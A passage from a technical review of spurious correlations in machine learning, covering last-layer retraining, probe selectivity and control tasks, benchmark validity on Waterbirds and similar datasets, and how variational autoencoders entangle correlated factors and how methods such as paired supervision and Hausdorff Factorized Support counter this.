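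A frozen encoder can also be useful when nobody has labelled the biasing factor. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for examples whose representations are closer to another class's average than to their own class's. A blue triangle, for instance, may lie closer to the average circle. The method treats these examples as the rare group, estimates what each class average would be if both groups were equally common, and rescales the encoder's dimensions to bring examples closer to that average. Fitting a new classifier to the rescaled representations raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points on average compared with ordinary training.

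Their proof that this finds the rare group requires a strong biasing factor. In their simplified model, if colour matches shape 90% of the time, the representation must vary at least 1.12 times as much with colour as with shape.

In other cases a new readout is not enough. Kirichenko and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different classes. An ordinary network went by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on pictures with misleading textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from the encoder.

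Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for signs of entanglement in individual neurons. In their training set of skin images, 46% of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin and none of the malignant ones did. Some neurons responded mainly to the lesion and others mainly to the patch. A third group responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one, and the refitted readout still used some of these neurons. Le and colleagues caution that the maps they used to see what neurons respond to may be inaccurate.

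Their accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Refitting raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The original network scored about the same on malignant lesions with a patch (65.0%), so patches do not explain its low score. The base rate is a more likely cause. Malignant cases made up 12% of the encoder's training data but half of the new readout's, which would make the new readout more likely to predict "malignant".

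### Correcting a representation with a few labels

A new readout can also separate factors that an encoder has mixed. Träuble and colleagues trained autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct pictures without labels. The autoencoders often stored two correlated factors as something like their sum and difference, and a linear map can recover the two factors from these.

Träuble and colleagues estimate such a map from a small number of labelled pictures. They use the labels to find the two codes that matter most for the correlated factors. They then fit a linear regression from those codes to the factors and replace the codes with its predictions, leaving the encoder unchanged.

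The table gives the pairwise entanglement score for object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D, averaged over 180 models at each correlation strength.

| Labelled pictures | σ = 0.2 (strongest correlation) | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Models trained without the correlation scored 0.08 for this pair. With 100 labels, the correction removed nearly all of the extra entanglement at σ = 0.4 and about 70% of it at σ = 0.2. Using 10,000 labels did little better, so a linear map of two codes probably cannot remove the remaining entanglement.

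The correction fails when the correlated factors are spread over more than two codes. If size and angle are spread over three, for example, a map from two of them leaves out part of the information, and the third code still mixes the factors after the correction.

A linear map can also fail when a factor has no natural order. Suppose red, green and blue are numbered 1, 2 and 3. A linear map that can't determine whether an object is red or blue may predict 2, which means green. Träuble and colleagues found that a small neural network could reduce the entanglement further in such cases. Neither map can restore a factor the encoder has lost.

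The labelled pictures should preferably come from balanced data. If the codes are noisy and the labelled pictures have the training correlation, least squares will reintroduce some of that correlation, as it did in the Gaussian example.

### Limits of probes

Readouts fitted after training are probes, so the results above depend on what a probe can establish. A probe fitted on correlated data can learn the correlation itself. For example, one probe appeared to find foot length in a dimension that held only height. The usual penalty on large weights can make this worse. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty favours directions in which the representation varies a lot, because a probe can use them with small weights. If the representation varies more with colour than with shape, the probe will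 tend to rely on colour.

One remedy is *whitening*, which transforms the representation so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of probes fitted on biased data by 13.5 points on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

Whitening removes the effect of scale but not of noise. In Holstege and colleagues' simplified model, the weight that remains on the biasing factor, after adjusting for its scale, follows the same formula as the weight on the other measurement in the Gaussian example. Balanced probe data are therefore still the better remedy.

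A powerful probe can also learn a distinction that the encoder has not made explicit. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They fitted probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They also fitted probes to a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which tag.

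A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. *Selectivity*, the real-task score minus the control-task score, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, while accuracy on the real task fell only to 97.2%.

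Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends treating low selectivity as inconclusive. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in the control task, so the control rewards pure memorisation in a way the real task does not. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly the labels can be described with the help of the representation. This measure accounts for the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

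When factors are correlated, the control should preserve the correlation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's written reasoning into another run will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position, so that the correlation between position and success remains. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

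The equivalent for shapes is to shuffle the shape labels separately among red objects and among blue ones. In the biased set, where colour matches shape 90% of the time, a probe that detects only colour scores 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero. If the representation contains both factors, a perfect probe scores 100% on the real labels by using shape and can reach 90% on the shuffled ones by using colour. On balanced data the scores are 100% and 50%, which makes the difference much easier to detect.

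Control tasks check the probe, but they do not show that the encoder learned the factor during training. Showing this requires a comparison encoder, such as the one trained only on the top halves of the Dominoes pictures.

Finally, a probe may decode a factor that the model does not use. The Dominoes network contained enough information to tell a 7 from a 9 almost perfectly, but its predictions did not use it. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the representation and run the rest of the model. If the final layer is linear, they can read the effect from its weights, such as the 0.14 in the Gaussian example.

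Such an edit can also help locate the correlation within a single model. Suppose repainting a red triangle blue changes the model's shape prediction. The researcher computes the representations of both versions, then replaces only the shape component of the red version with that of the blue one. If the prediction changes, the encoder has let colour affect its shape component. If the prediction changes only when the researcher replaces the rest of the representation, the readout is using colour directly. However, the edited representation may be unlike any the model produces from a real picture, so the result is worth checking against the four-way design.

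## Ruling out other causes of a fall on the balanced set

Tracing a fall in accuracy to the encoder or the readout makes sense only if the correlation in the training data caused the fall. Noisy inputs, a changed base rate and small test groups can also lower the score, but a good reference model and a large enough test set control for most of these effects. Some other causes can remain even with both precautions.

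### Unfamiliar combinations

The biased set of triangles and circles, with a correlation of 0.8, has 1,000 blue triangles, while the control set has 5,000. If the biased model does badly on blue triangles, it may have learned to associate shape with colour, or it may have been trained on too few blue triangles. Either cause would lower accuracy on the rare combinations but not on the common ones.

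The researcher can separate the two explanations by training a further model on 1,000 pictures of each combination. Its training set has as few blue triangles as the biased model's, but colour does not predict shape in it. Suppose the reference model gets 90% of blue triangles right, the biased model 70% and this model 87%. Scarcity then probably explains no more than 3 of the 20 points lost. It may explain less, because this model is also trained on fewer triangles overall (2,000 instead of 10,000). For the same reason, a low score for this model would not show which explanation is right.

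In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) made a similar comparison with photographs. They collected pictures of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, with as many images in each group as Waterbirds has, so the rare groups are just as small. But a linear readout of pretrained features could not tell the two regions apart, so a model can hardly use region as a clue. After ordinary training, the standard deviation of accuracy across groups was 6.5 points, compared with 12.7 on Waterbirds. Accuracy can evidently differ a good deal between groups without any usable correlation, though the two tasks also differ in difficulty.

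Combinations that are missing altogether are a harder case. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained autoencoders on dSprites with some combinations left out. They first divided each of the five factors into three ranges and removed one of the 243 resulting combinations, a kind of ellipse in one corner. All the models could reconstruct it. They then removed every image with a square in the right half, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. No model could reconstruct the missing images, and most failures were a blob or another shape drawn in the correct place.

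In a second task, the model had to copy a single property from one picture to another. The table gives its average error, measured as negative log-likelihood.

| Left out of training | Error on training pictures | Error on left-out pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One combination of all five factors | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A whole range of combinations | 50.1 | 346.1 |

Montero and colleagues also gave a decoder the true factor values instead of an encoder's codes. It still could not draw the missing squares, so a model can fail on new combinations even when its representation is perfectly factorised. In a follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues found that encoders fail too. Their models had disentanglement scores above 0.95, but the codes for unseen squares on the right lay among those for familiar pictures. Researchers should therefore measure factorisation separately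 on the rare combinations, since a high score on the common ones may not carry over.

These experiments do not show that unfamiliarity alone causes the fall, because deleting combinations also makes the factors dependent. If the three shapes are equally common and half of each are on the right, removing the right-hand squares creates a correlation of −0.41 between being a square and being on the right, which the decoder may have learned. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports that classifiers fitted to autoencoder codes often did no better than chance on new combinations of shape and size. The paper argues against a learned correlation because linear classifiers did even worse, but a linear readout can learn a correlation too, as least squares did in the Gaussian example.

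A better control scatters the missing combinations across the training data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) uses a grid of two factors with n values each and includes every value in exactly k combinations. With ten shapes and ten colours, for example, each shape can miss a different colour, so knowing the colour rules out only one shape in ten. If a model does well on the balanced set when the gaps are scattered, but fails when the same number of gaps follow the biased pattern, the pattern is the more likely cause.

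The control should match the number of combinations as well as the number of pictures. In networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch, more combinations helped with unseen combinations, but more pictures of the same combinations did not. They also prove that two combinations per value are enough if the representation of an object is the sum of a part for its shape and a part for its colour. With two shapes and two colours, for example, the representation of a blue triangle is that of a red triangle, plus that of a blue circle, minus that of a red circle, so those three determine it.

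The kind of model also matters. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) describes two autoencoders trained on pictures of circles that never appeared in the middle of the frame. One handled the missing positions almost perfectly, while the other, with a more conventional decoder, became more entangled than when trained on the complete data. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports some success with a model that represents each object separately. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the link between disentanglement and generalising to new combinations unclear, and treats interacting factors as the hard case.

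### A hidden third factor

Balancing one pair of factors can also change something else. Suppose restaurant reviews that mention ambiance are usually longer than those that don't. In the biased set, positive reviews mention ambiance and negative ones don't, so the positive reviews are also usually longer. A model that predicts sentiment from length will then fail on the counter-examples, just as a model that relies on ambiance will. The reference model doesn't help tell these two explanations apart, because balancing ambiance against sentiment also balances length.

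If researchers have recorded the third factor, they can match on it. For length, they sort the reviews into bands of similar length and take equal numbers of all four combinations from each band, for both training and testing. If the fall disappears in a model trained on matched reviews that keep the original correlation between ambiance and sentiment, length was the likely cause. Matching reduces the amount of data and cannot control for unrecorded factors. Bell and colleagues mention two well-known cases from earlier research in which models relied on such factors: scanner features in chest X-ray classifiers and dialect in hate-speech detectors.

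Controlled edits need fewer records. The researcher can delete the sentence about ambiance from a review, or add one, and leave the rest unchanged, so any change in the prediction comes from the edit. Replacing the sentence with a neutral one of the same length is better than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the review.

Bell and colleagues made edits of this kind to whole datasets. To measure how much a correlation harms a model, they compare an ordinary model with one trained on the same data after giving each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group:

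K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ordinary model) ]

A high K means that the reweighted model predicts the worst group much better. Covering the backgrounds in Waterbirds with increasing amounts of noise, or replacing them with plain grey, lowered K. Background noise did not lower K in a version of the dataset without the correlation. This is good evidence that the backgrounds caused the original problem.

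They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with the same group sizes but with urban and rural backgrounds. K was 1.32 for both datasets, so a peculiarity of the water and forest photographs is unlikely to explain the result. However, both datasets use the same birds and pasting method.

### Earlier training

Most experiments on Waterbirds start from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, so the result depends on more than the biased set. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) point out in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* that the bird photographs in Waterbirds overlap with ImageNet. The encoder may already have been trained on some of the same birds in front of their original backgrounds. Izmailov and colleagues' results showed that such an encoder can tell the two types of bird apart fairly well before training on Waterbirds. If the fall is small, pretraining may therefore be the reason.

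The choice of pretrained network also has a large effect. Zhang and colleagues trained eight ImageNet-pretrained networks of similar size on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 34% to 52%. Two of the networks with the same architecture but different pretraining recipes scored 44% and 51%.

Pretraining can also add correlations, since large image collections are not balanced either. Uselis and colleagues counted noun-adjective pairs in LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned images, and found most pairs never occurred. Even plausible ones such as "melted apple" were rare or absent. The pretrained networks they tested did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect.

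Researchers can test whether pretraining caused the fall by training from random weights, but a low score from such a model may only reflect too little training data. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, and Zhang and colleagues found that networks without pretraining failed to learn features that generalise. The reference model must therefore start from random weights too, and the training set may have to be much larger, which is easiest with generated images. If that is impractical, researchers can use balanced data to fit a readout to the pretrained encoder before and after the biased training, and report the difference.

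### Tuning on balanced data

Researchers choose a learning rate, a penalty on large weights and a stopping point by checking accuracy on validation data. If those data are balanced, this tends to favor the version of the model that relies least on the correlation, even though the model never trains on balanced data.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) measured how much worst-group accuracy depends on the metric used for tuning. Its method trains an ordinary model, finds the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on them. Training uses no group labels, but tuning for worst-group accuracy requires a validation set that has them. On Waterbirds, the method's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when tuned this way and 62.5% when tuned for average accuracy. Two other methods that train without group labels lost 14 and 34 points from the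 same change, and on CelebA the three methods lost 28 to 53 points.

Very few labels are enough to have this effect. With 119 validation images, a tenth of the original number, the method still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds. With half that many, it dropped to 76.0%.

Tuning this way is sensible if the goal is a model that works well in every group, but it can distort the results if the goal is to find out what a model learns from biased data. In that case, the validation set should have the same correlation as the training set, or the paper should report both kinds of tuning. Uselis and colleagues go further by choosing the best checkpoint on the test set itself, which they state openly. They wanted to give the models every advantage, so the failures they report are more convincing and the successes are less convincing.

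### Two results for ordinary training on Waterbirds

The combined effect of such choices can be larger than the effects papers set out to measure. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues give the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds as 72.6%, while Zhang and colleagues give it as 34.4%.

The 72.6% apparently comes from Liu and colleagues, whose average and worst-group figures for Waterbirds are identical. The table therefore compares their set-up with that of Zhang and colleagues.

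| | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 4,795 | About half of these |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Length of training | Up to 300 passes through the data | 100 passes |
| Random cropping and flipping | No | Yes |
| Choice of settings | Highest worst-group accuracy in validation | Grid search, while limiting overfitting |
| Average accuracy | 97.3% | 81.1% |
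| Worst-group accuracy | 72.6% | 34.4% |

Zhang and colleagues used half of the data because they were studying privacy attacks, which require models trained with and without each example. That left about 28 training images of water birds on land. The smaller dataset probably explains only part of the gap. In Dharmasiri and colleagues' experiment, cutting the training subset from 60% to 40% of Waterbirds led to a drop of only about 9 points.

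The model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment got only about half of the *training* images in its worst group right. Its failure to fit even these few counterexamples suggests that the stronger penalty or shorter training also played a part. Neither paper varies these choices one at a time, so the exact cause is unknown.

The difference in average accuracy is partly due to weighting. The 97.3% is an average weighted by each group's share of the training set, where most examples come from the easy groups. The unweighted mean of Liu and colleagues' four group accuracies is 85.4%, much closer to 81.1%.

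Other papers report different figures for ordinary training, such as 60% in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) and about 74% in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. A gain of 10 or 20 points over a figure copied from another paper is therefore hard to interpret. Copying can also lose important details. Li and colleagues list the 72.6% and 86.7% from *Just Train Twice* as results without group labels in validation, but *Just Train Twice* used such labels for both.

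### Choosing a benchmark

Even with a careful set-up, a result may hold only for one benchmark. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 training methods. Rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs in varied surroundings, were negatively correlated. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++.

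They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **Failure of ordinary training.** An ordinary model should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should rank methods much as other benchmarks with a similar K do, and agree less with benchmarks whose K is further away.

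The table gives their figures for eight existing benchmarks. The two middle columns are standard deviations in percentage points, and the last shows how steeply agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
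| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured handwritten digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (image backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

They judge that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements and MultiNLI fails the third. They set no fixed thresholds, so whether borderline cases such as MetaShift pass is a matter of opinion. ImageNetBG may also have done badly because the version they used has no background labels, so groups can't be compared properly.

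Low accuracy is weak evidence of a learned correlation, as the results on NICO++ show. The best of the 22 methods reached only 37.8% in its worst group, but K was −0.47, meaning that giving the rare groups more weight made an ordinary model worse. The task is evidently hard for some reason other than a learned correlation.

To choose a method, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K for one's own data and using the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In their test on eight datasets, this rule gave the best result on five, including one tie. Most of the gains were small, though, and on MetaShift the recommended method was almost 8 points worse than the method with the best average over valid benchmarks. Mean worst-group accuracy across the eight datasets was 71.8% with the closest-benchmark rule, 72.3% with the method that had the best average over valid benchmarks,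 and 71.5% with the method that had the best average over all benchmarks. These results therefore support discarding invalid benchmarks at least as much as they support picking the most similar one. Calculating K also requires group labels, and K values from different kinds of model, such as image and text networks, are not comparable.

### A checklist for published results

1. How did a reference model score on the same balanced set, and did it have the same amount of training data and the same base rates?
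2. How many independent test examples does the smallest group contain, and how much do repeated training runs differ?
3. Were the failing combinations rare or absent in training? Does a model with equally few examples, but no correlation, fail on them too?
4. What else differs between the common and the rare combinations, and did the researchers match or edit the examples to check?
5. What data had the encoder seen before the biased training?
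6. Which data did the researchers use to choose the settings and the stopping point?
7. Does the paper give the accuracy for each combination, and how does it weight the average?
8. Did the researchers run the baselines themselves, with the same data and the same effort at tuning?
9. Does removing the correlation, or giving the rare groups more weight, actually improve accuracy on this benchmark?

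## Results for autoencoders trained without labels

Much of the evidence on learned correlations comes from autoencoders. They are trained without labels for the factors, so any separation of the factors must come from the images, the architecture and the training objective.

The usual kind is the *variational autoencoder* (VAE). Its encoder turns a picture x into a few codes, and gives each code a mean and a variance instead of a single value. The decoder receives a random draw z from this distribution and has to reproduce the picture. Training maximises

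E[log p(x | z)] − D[ q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ]

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's distribution q(z | x) close to a fixed *prior* p(z), usually a set of independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the training pictures are under the model. Drawing codes from the prior and decoding them produces new pictures.

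### Why independent codes favour mixing

Träuble and colleagues prove that a prior that makes a model's codes independent works against separating correlated factors. They show in Proposition 1 that when the true factors in the training data are dependent, a model with this prior can reach the best possible likelihood if and only if its codes are entangled.

The idea of the proof is simple. If the decoder can draw any combination of factors perfectly, the model can fall short only by generating the combinations in the wrong proportions. Its shortfall in average log-likelihood is

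D[ p\*(c) ‖ p_θ(c) ]

where p\*(c) is the true distribution of the factors and p_θ(c) is the one the model generates. In a disentangled model, each factor depends on one code of its own. The codes are independent, so the generated factors are independent too, and their distribution cannot match the training data.

If height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8, a disentangled model generates too many tall people with small feet. At best, it matches the distribution of each factor separately. Its average log-likelihood is then below the maximum by the mutual information between the factors, which is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats per picture (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that uses the sum and the difference as its codes, each divided by its standard deviation, reaches the maximum.

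When the factors are correlated, entangled models reach a higher likelihood than disentangled ones. This is a worse problem than the one in Locatello and colleagues' 2018 impossibility result, which showed that when the factors are independent, both kinds of model can reach the same likelihood, so comparing likelihoods cannot distinguish them.

The proposition assumes a smooth, invertible map between the factors and a set of independent codes, so it does not strictly cover categories such as shape. The formula for the shortfall also requires each picture to determine its factor values, but a picture of a dSprites square does not determine the square's orientation. The result concerns the best possible likelihood, whereas training maximises a lower bound and rarely reaches the optimum. Half a nat is also small compared with the reconstruction errors in Montero and colleagues' experiments,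 which were in the tens, so other influences on training could outweigh it.

A prior that can learn a correlation of 0.8 between the codes avoids the problem, because a disentangled model can then match the data exactly. But many entangled models can match it too, since a flexible prior can fit whatever dependence their codes have, so the change of prior doesn't favor separating the factors. Łazęcka and Szczurek describe a model called iVAE that makes the codes independent only for given values of some other variables, which must be recorded. This determines the codes up to a limited set of transformations.

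### The entanglement that Träuble and colleagues measured

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. The unsupervised models were six kinds of VAE, each trained with six settings and five random seeds, for a total of 180 models per combination of dataset and correlation strength. Each of the five datasets had one correlated pair of factors. The table shows the average pairwise entanglement score for that pair and, for comparison, the median score of the other pairs.

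| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Shapes3D: object colour, object size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D: object colour, viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.09–0.10 |
| dSprites: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
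| MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

In Shapes3D the effect is large and grows with the correlation. It nearly disappears at σ = 0.7, where the correlation coefficient is only about 0.16. In dSprites and MPI3D the scores rise in the same order, but by only 0.06 and 0.04.

The rise may be smaller in those datasets partly because the models separated the factors poorly even without correlation. When Roth and colleagues later trained one of the same methods on uncorrelated data, its DCI disentanglement score was 71% on Shapes3D, 32% on dSprites and 26% on MPI3D. If every factor is spread over many codes, each code has low importance for it, which keeps the pairwise score low. A version of the score based on mutual information rises more clearly in dSprites, from 0.14 to 0.34. That version would also rise if the factors were correlated in the examples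 used for scoring, and Träuble and colleagues do not specify whether they were.

All six methods mixed the correlated pair in Shapes3D, with scores between 0.28 and 0.48 at σ = 0.2. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalize statistical dependence among the codes, had the lowest scores without correlation (0.03 and 0.05) and the highest at σ = 0.2 (0.48 and 0.41). One would expect this from Proposition 1, since a stronger push towards independent codes helps when the factors are independent and hurts when they are not.

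Träuble and colleagues also changed one code at a time and decoded the result to see what each code does. With a strong correlation, they typically found two codes that each changed both factors. One code followed the long axis of the data, so that the object grew as the viewing angle increased. The other followed the perpendicular short axis. Even when they moved the short-axis code through its full range, the pictures seemed to stay within the spread of the training data.

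In the Gaussian example, if the codes are the scaled sum and difference of height and foot length, moving the sum code by one standard deviation changes both by 0.95. Moving the difference code by the same amount changes them by only 0.32, in opposite directions. Draws from the prior therefore rarely produce a very tall person with very small feet.

Proposition 1 alone does not predict these two axes, because another pair of independent codes, height and (foot length − 0.8 × height) / 0.6, reaches the same likelihood. Earlier theoretical work, which Träuble and colleagues cite, found that VAEs tend to learn codes that change the picture in locally orthogonal directions, much as principal component analysis does. This probably explains why the model learned these axes and not the other pair. If height and foot length have equal and orthogonal effects on the picture, the scaled sum and difference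 are the only independent codes with this property, apart from swapping the two codes or changing their signs.

The mixing also made predictions less fair. Träuble and colleagues treated one of the correlated factors as a protected attribute and predicted the other, then measured how much the predictions varied with the protected attribute. Unfairness rose with the strength of the training correlation. The test data appear to have been balanced, because some models in a later experiment had zero unfairness and nearly perfect separation. On correlated test data, even perfect predictions would have varied with the protected attribute.

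### Pictures of combinations that training left out

The same models handled unfamiliar combinations surprisingly well. Träuble and colleagues took the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2 and gave it pictures with combinations of size and viewing angle that had a numerically zero probability in training, such as the smallest object at the largest angle. The model reconstructed these pictures, and when the researchers started from one of them and changed the codes for the other factors, the output changed as expected.

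The codes explain how this was possible. On a plot of the two mixed codes, the training pictures of equal size lie along one set of lines and those of equal angle along another. The lines are slanted relative to the axes but form a regular grid, and the codes for the unseen pictures fell where that grid would continue. The best models trained with correlated object colours showed similar patterns, even though colours have no natural order.

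This evidence is visual and comes from a few models chosen for their high scores, so it does not show how often autoencoders generalise this way. Montero and colleagues' models could not draw squares on the right of the picture after training on images in which squares appeared only elsewhere. The results may differ because the factors differ. In Shapes3D, the viewing angle mostly changes the room around the object, so a decoder can combine a familiar object with a familiar room. To draw a square in a new place, a decoder must produce the square's edges where it has drawn only other shapes.

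Träuble and colleagues open with the example of a model that replaces height and foot length with a single "size" code, which would lose the difference between them. The models they trained kept the difference between correlated factors in a second code. The two codes were entangled, in that neither represented one factor alone, but together they still identified both factors. This is why a linear correction with 100 labels could remove much of the mixing.

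The mixing was still worse than a rotation. A plain sum and difference would keep the directions for height and foot length at right angles, but a VAE pushes both codes towards the same variance. In the Gaussian example, this stretches the difference three times as much as the sum, so the cosine between the two directions becomes −0.8, an overlap of 0.64. Changing foot length alone requires moving both codes by the right amounts, and a decision based on either code alone depends on both factors. "Entangled" here describes how the model arranges the information, and an entangled model may still be able to represent a tall person with small feet.

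### Pairs that differ in one factor

A small amount of extra information during training largely prevents the mixing. Träuble and colleagues tested a method that Locatello and others had developed for uncorrelated data. It trains the model on pairs of pictures that differ in one factor, with no label for which factor.

For each pair, the method compares the encoder's distributions for the two pictures, code by code. It treats the code with the largest divergence as the one that changed. For every other code, it replaces the two distributions with their average. The decoder must then reconstruct both pictures. Suppose only the object's size differs. If size affects both a sum code and a difference code, averaging either one loses part of the change and makes the reconstruction worse, so the model does better if size has a code of its own.

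Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models this way on Shapes3D. The pairs followed the training correlation. When the differing factor was object size, for instance, its new value was a size likely at that viewing angle, so the two pictures often differed very little. At every correlation strength, the models still separated the factors much better than the unsupervised ones, often with a perfect DCI score. Unfairness was also much lower.

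Another 1,020 models were trained on pairs that sometimes broke the correlation. In one version, the correlation came from a hidden common cause, so whichever of the two factors changed could take any value. In the second, one factor caused the other, so only the cause could vary freely. The results were similar, including at σ = 0.1, so breaking the correlation within pairs does not seem necessary.

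Video of a robot could provide suitable pairs, since neighbouring frames may differ only in the position of one joint. Pairs are harder to find in fairness research, because nobody can photograph the same person with a different sex or ethnicity. The pairs in the experiments also differed in exactly one factor, which will often not be true of frames from real video.

### Factorised support

Roth and colleagues tried to separate correlated factors without pairs or labels. Their method replaces the assumption that factors are independent with a weaker one, that every combination of values is possible. In their terms, the support is *factorised*, which means that it equals the set of all combinations of the individual factors' possible values:

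S(z₁, z₂) = S(z₁) × S(z₂)

The factors can still be strongly correlated. Wang and Jordan had reached the same principle in 2021 from work on causality.

The assumption helps because mixing factors changes the shape of the support. If height and foot length can each take any value in a fixed range, the possible combinations fill a square. Plotted by their sum and difference, the same combinations fill a diamond. The largest sum cannot occur with the largest difference, so the support is not factorised.

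To turn this into a training penalty, Roth and colleagues use the *Hausdorff distance*, which measures how far apart two sets are:

1. Encode a batch of pictures, typically 64.
2. Choose two of the codes. Combine every value of one with every value of the other, which gives 64² = 4,096 points.
3. For each of these points, find the distance to the nearest real point in the batch.
4. Keep the largest of these distances.
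5. Repeat for other pairs of codes and add up the results.

The full Hausdorff distance also includes the distance from the real points to the recombined ones, which is always zero because the recombined points include every real point.

A batch might contain four people, one for each combination of height 0 or 1 and foot length 0 or 1. If the codes are height and foot length, recombining them gives the same four points, so the distance is 0. If the codes are their sum and difference, the real points are (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). Recombining these values gives points such as (2, 1), which is 1 unit from the nearest real point, so the distance is 1.

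A model trained on the penalty alone could reduce it to zero by giving every picture the same codes. Roth and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with the reconstruction error and, in some versions, with the usual VAE terms. They call the method Hausdorff Factorized Support, or HFS.

They trained more than 20,000 models on three benchmarks, with up to 14 correlation settings, and computed the main DCI scores on uncorrelated test data. They reported a relative gain over standard methods of up to 61%. Relative gains look large where scores are low. In one dSprites setting, for example, the score doubled, but only from 9.5% to 19.7%.

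The next table shows their median scores for Shapes3D. β-VAE is a VAE that gives extra weight to the prior term. The last column gives the score of a hypothetical model that mixes each correlated pair evenly over two codes but separates everything else perfectly, assuming all codes have equal weight.

| Correlation in training | β-VAE | β-VAE with HFS | Only correlated pairs mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
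| None | 70.7% | 91.2% | – |
| One pair, σ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Two pairs, σ = 0.1 | 55.6% | 67.6% | 74% |
| Three pairs, σ = 0.1 | 37.1% | 47.9% | 61% |
| One factor with all others, σ = 0.2 | 38.0% | 63.5% | – |

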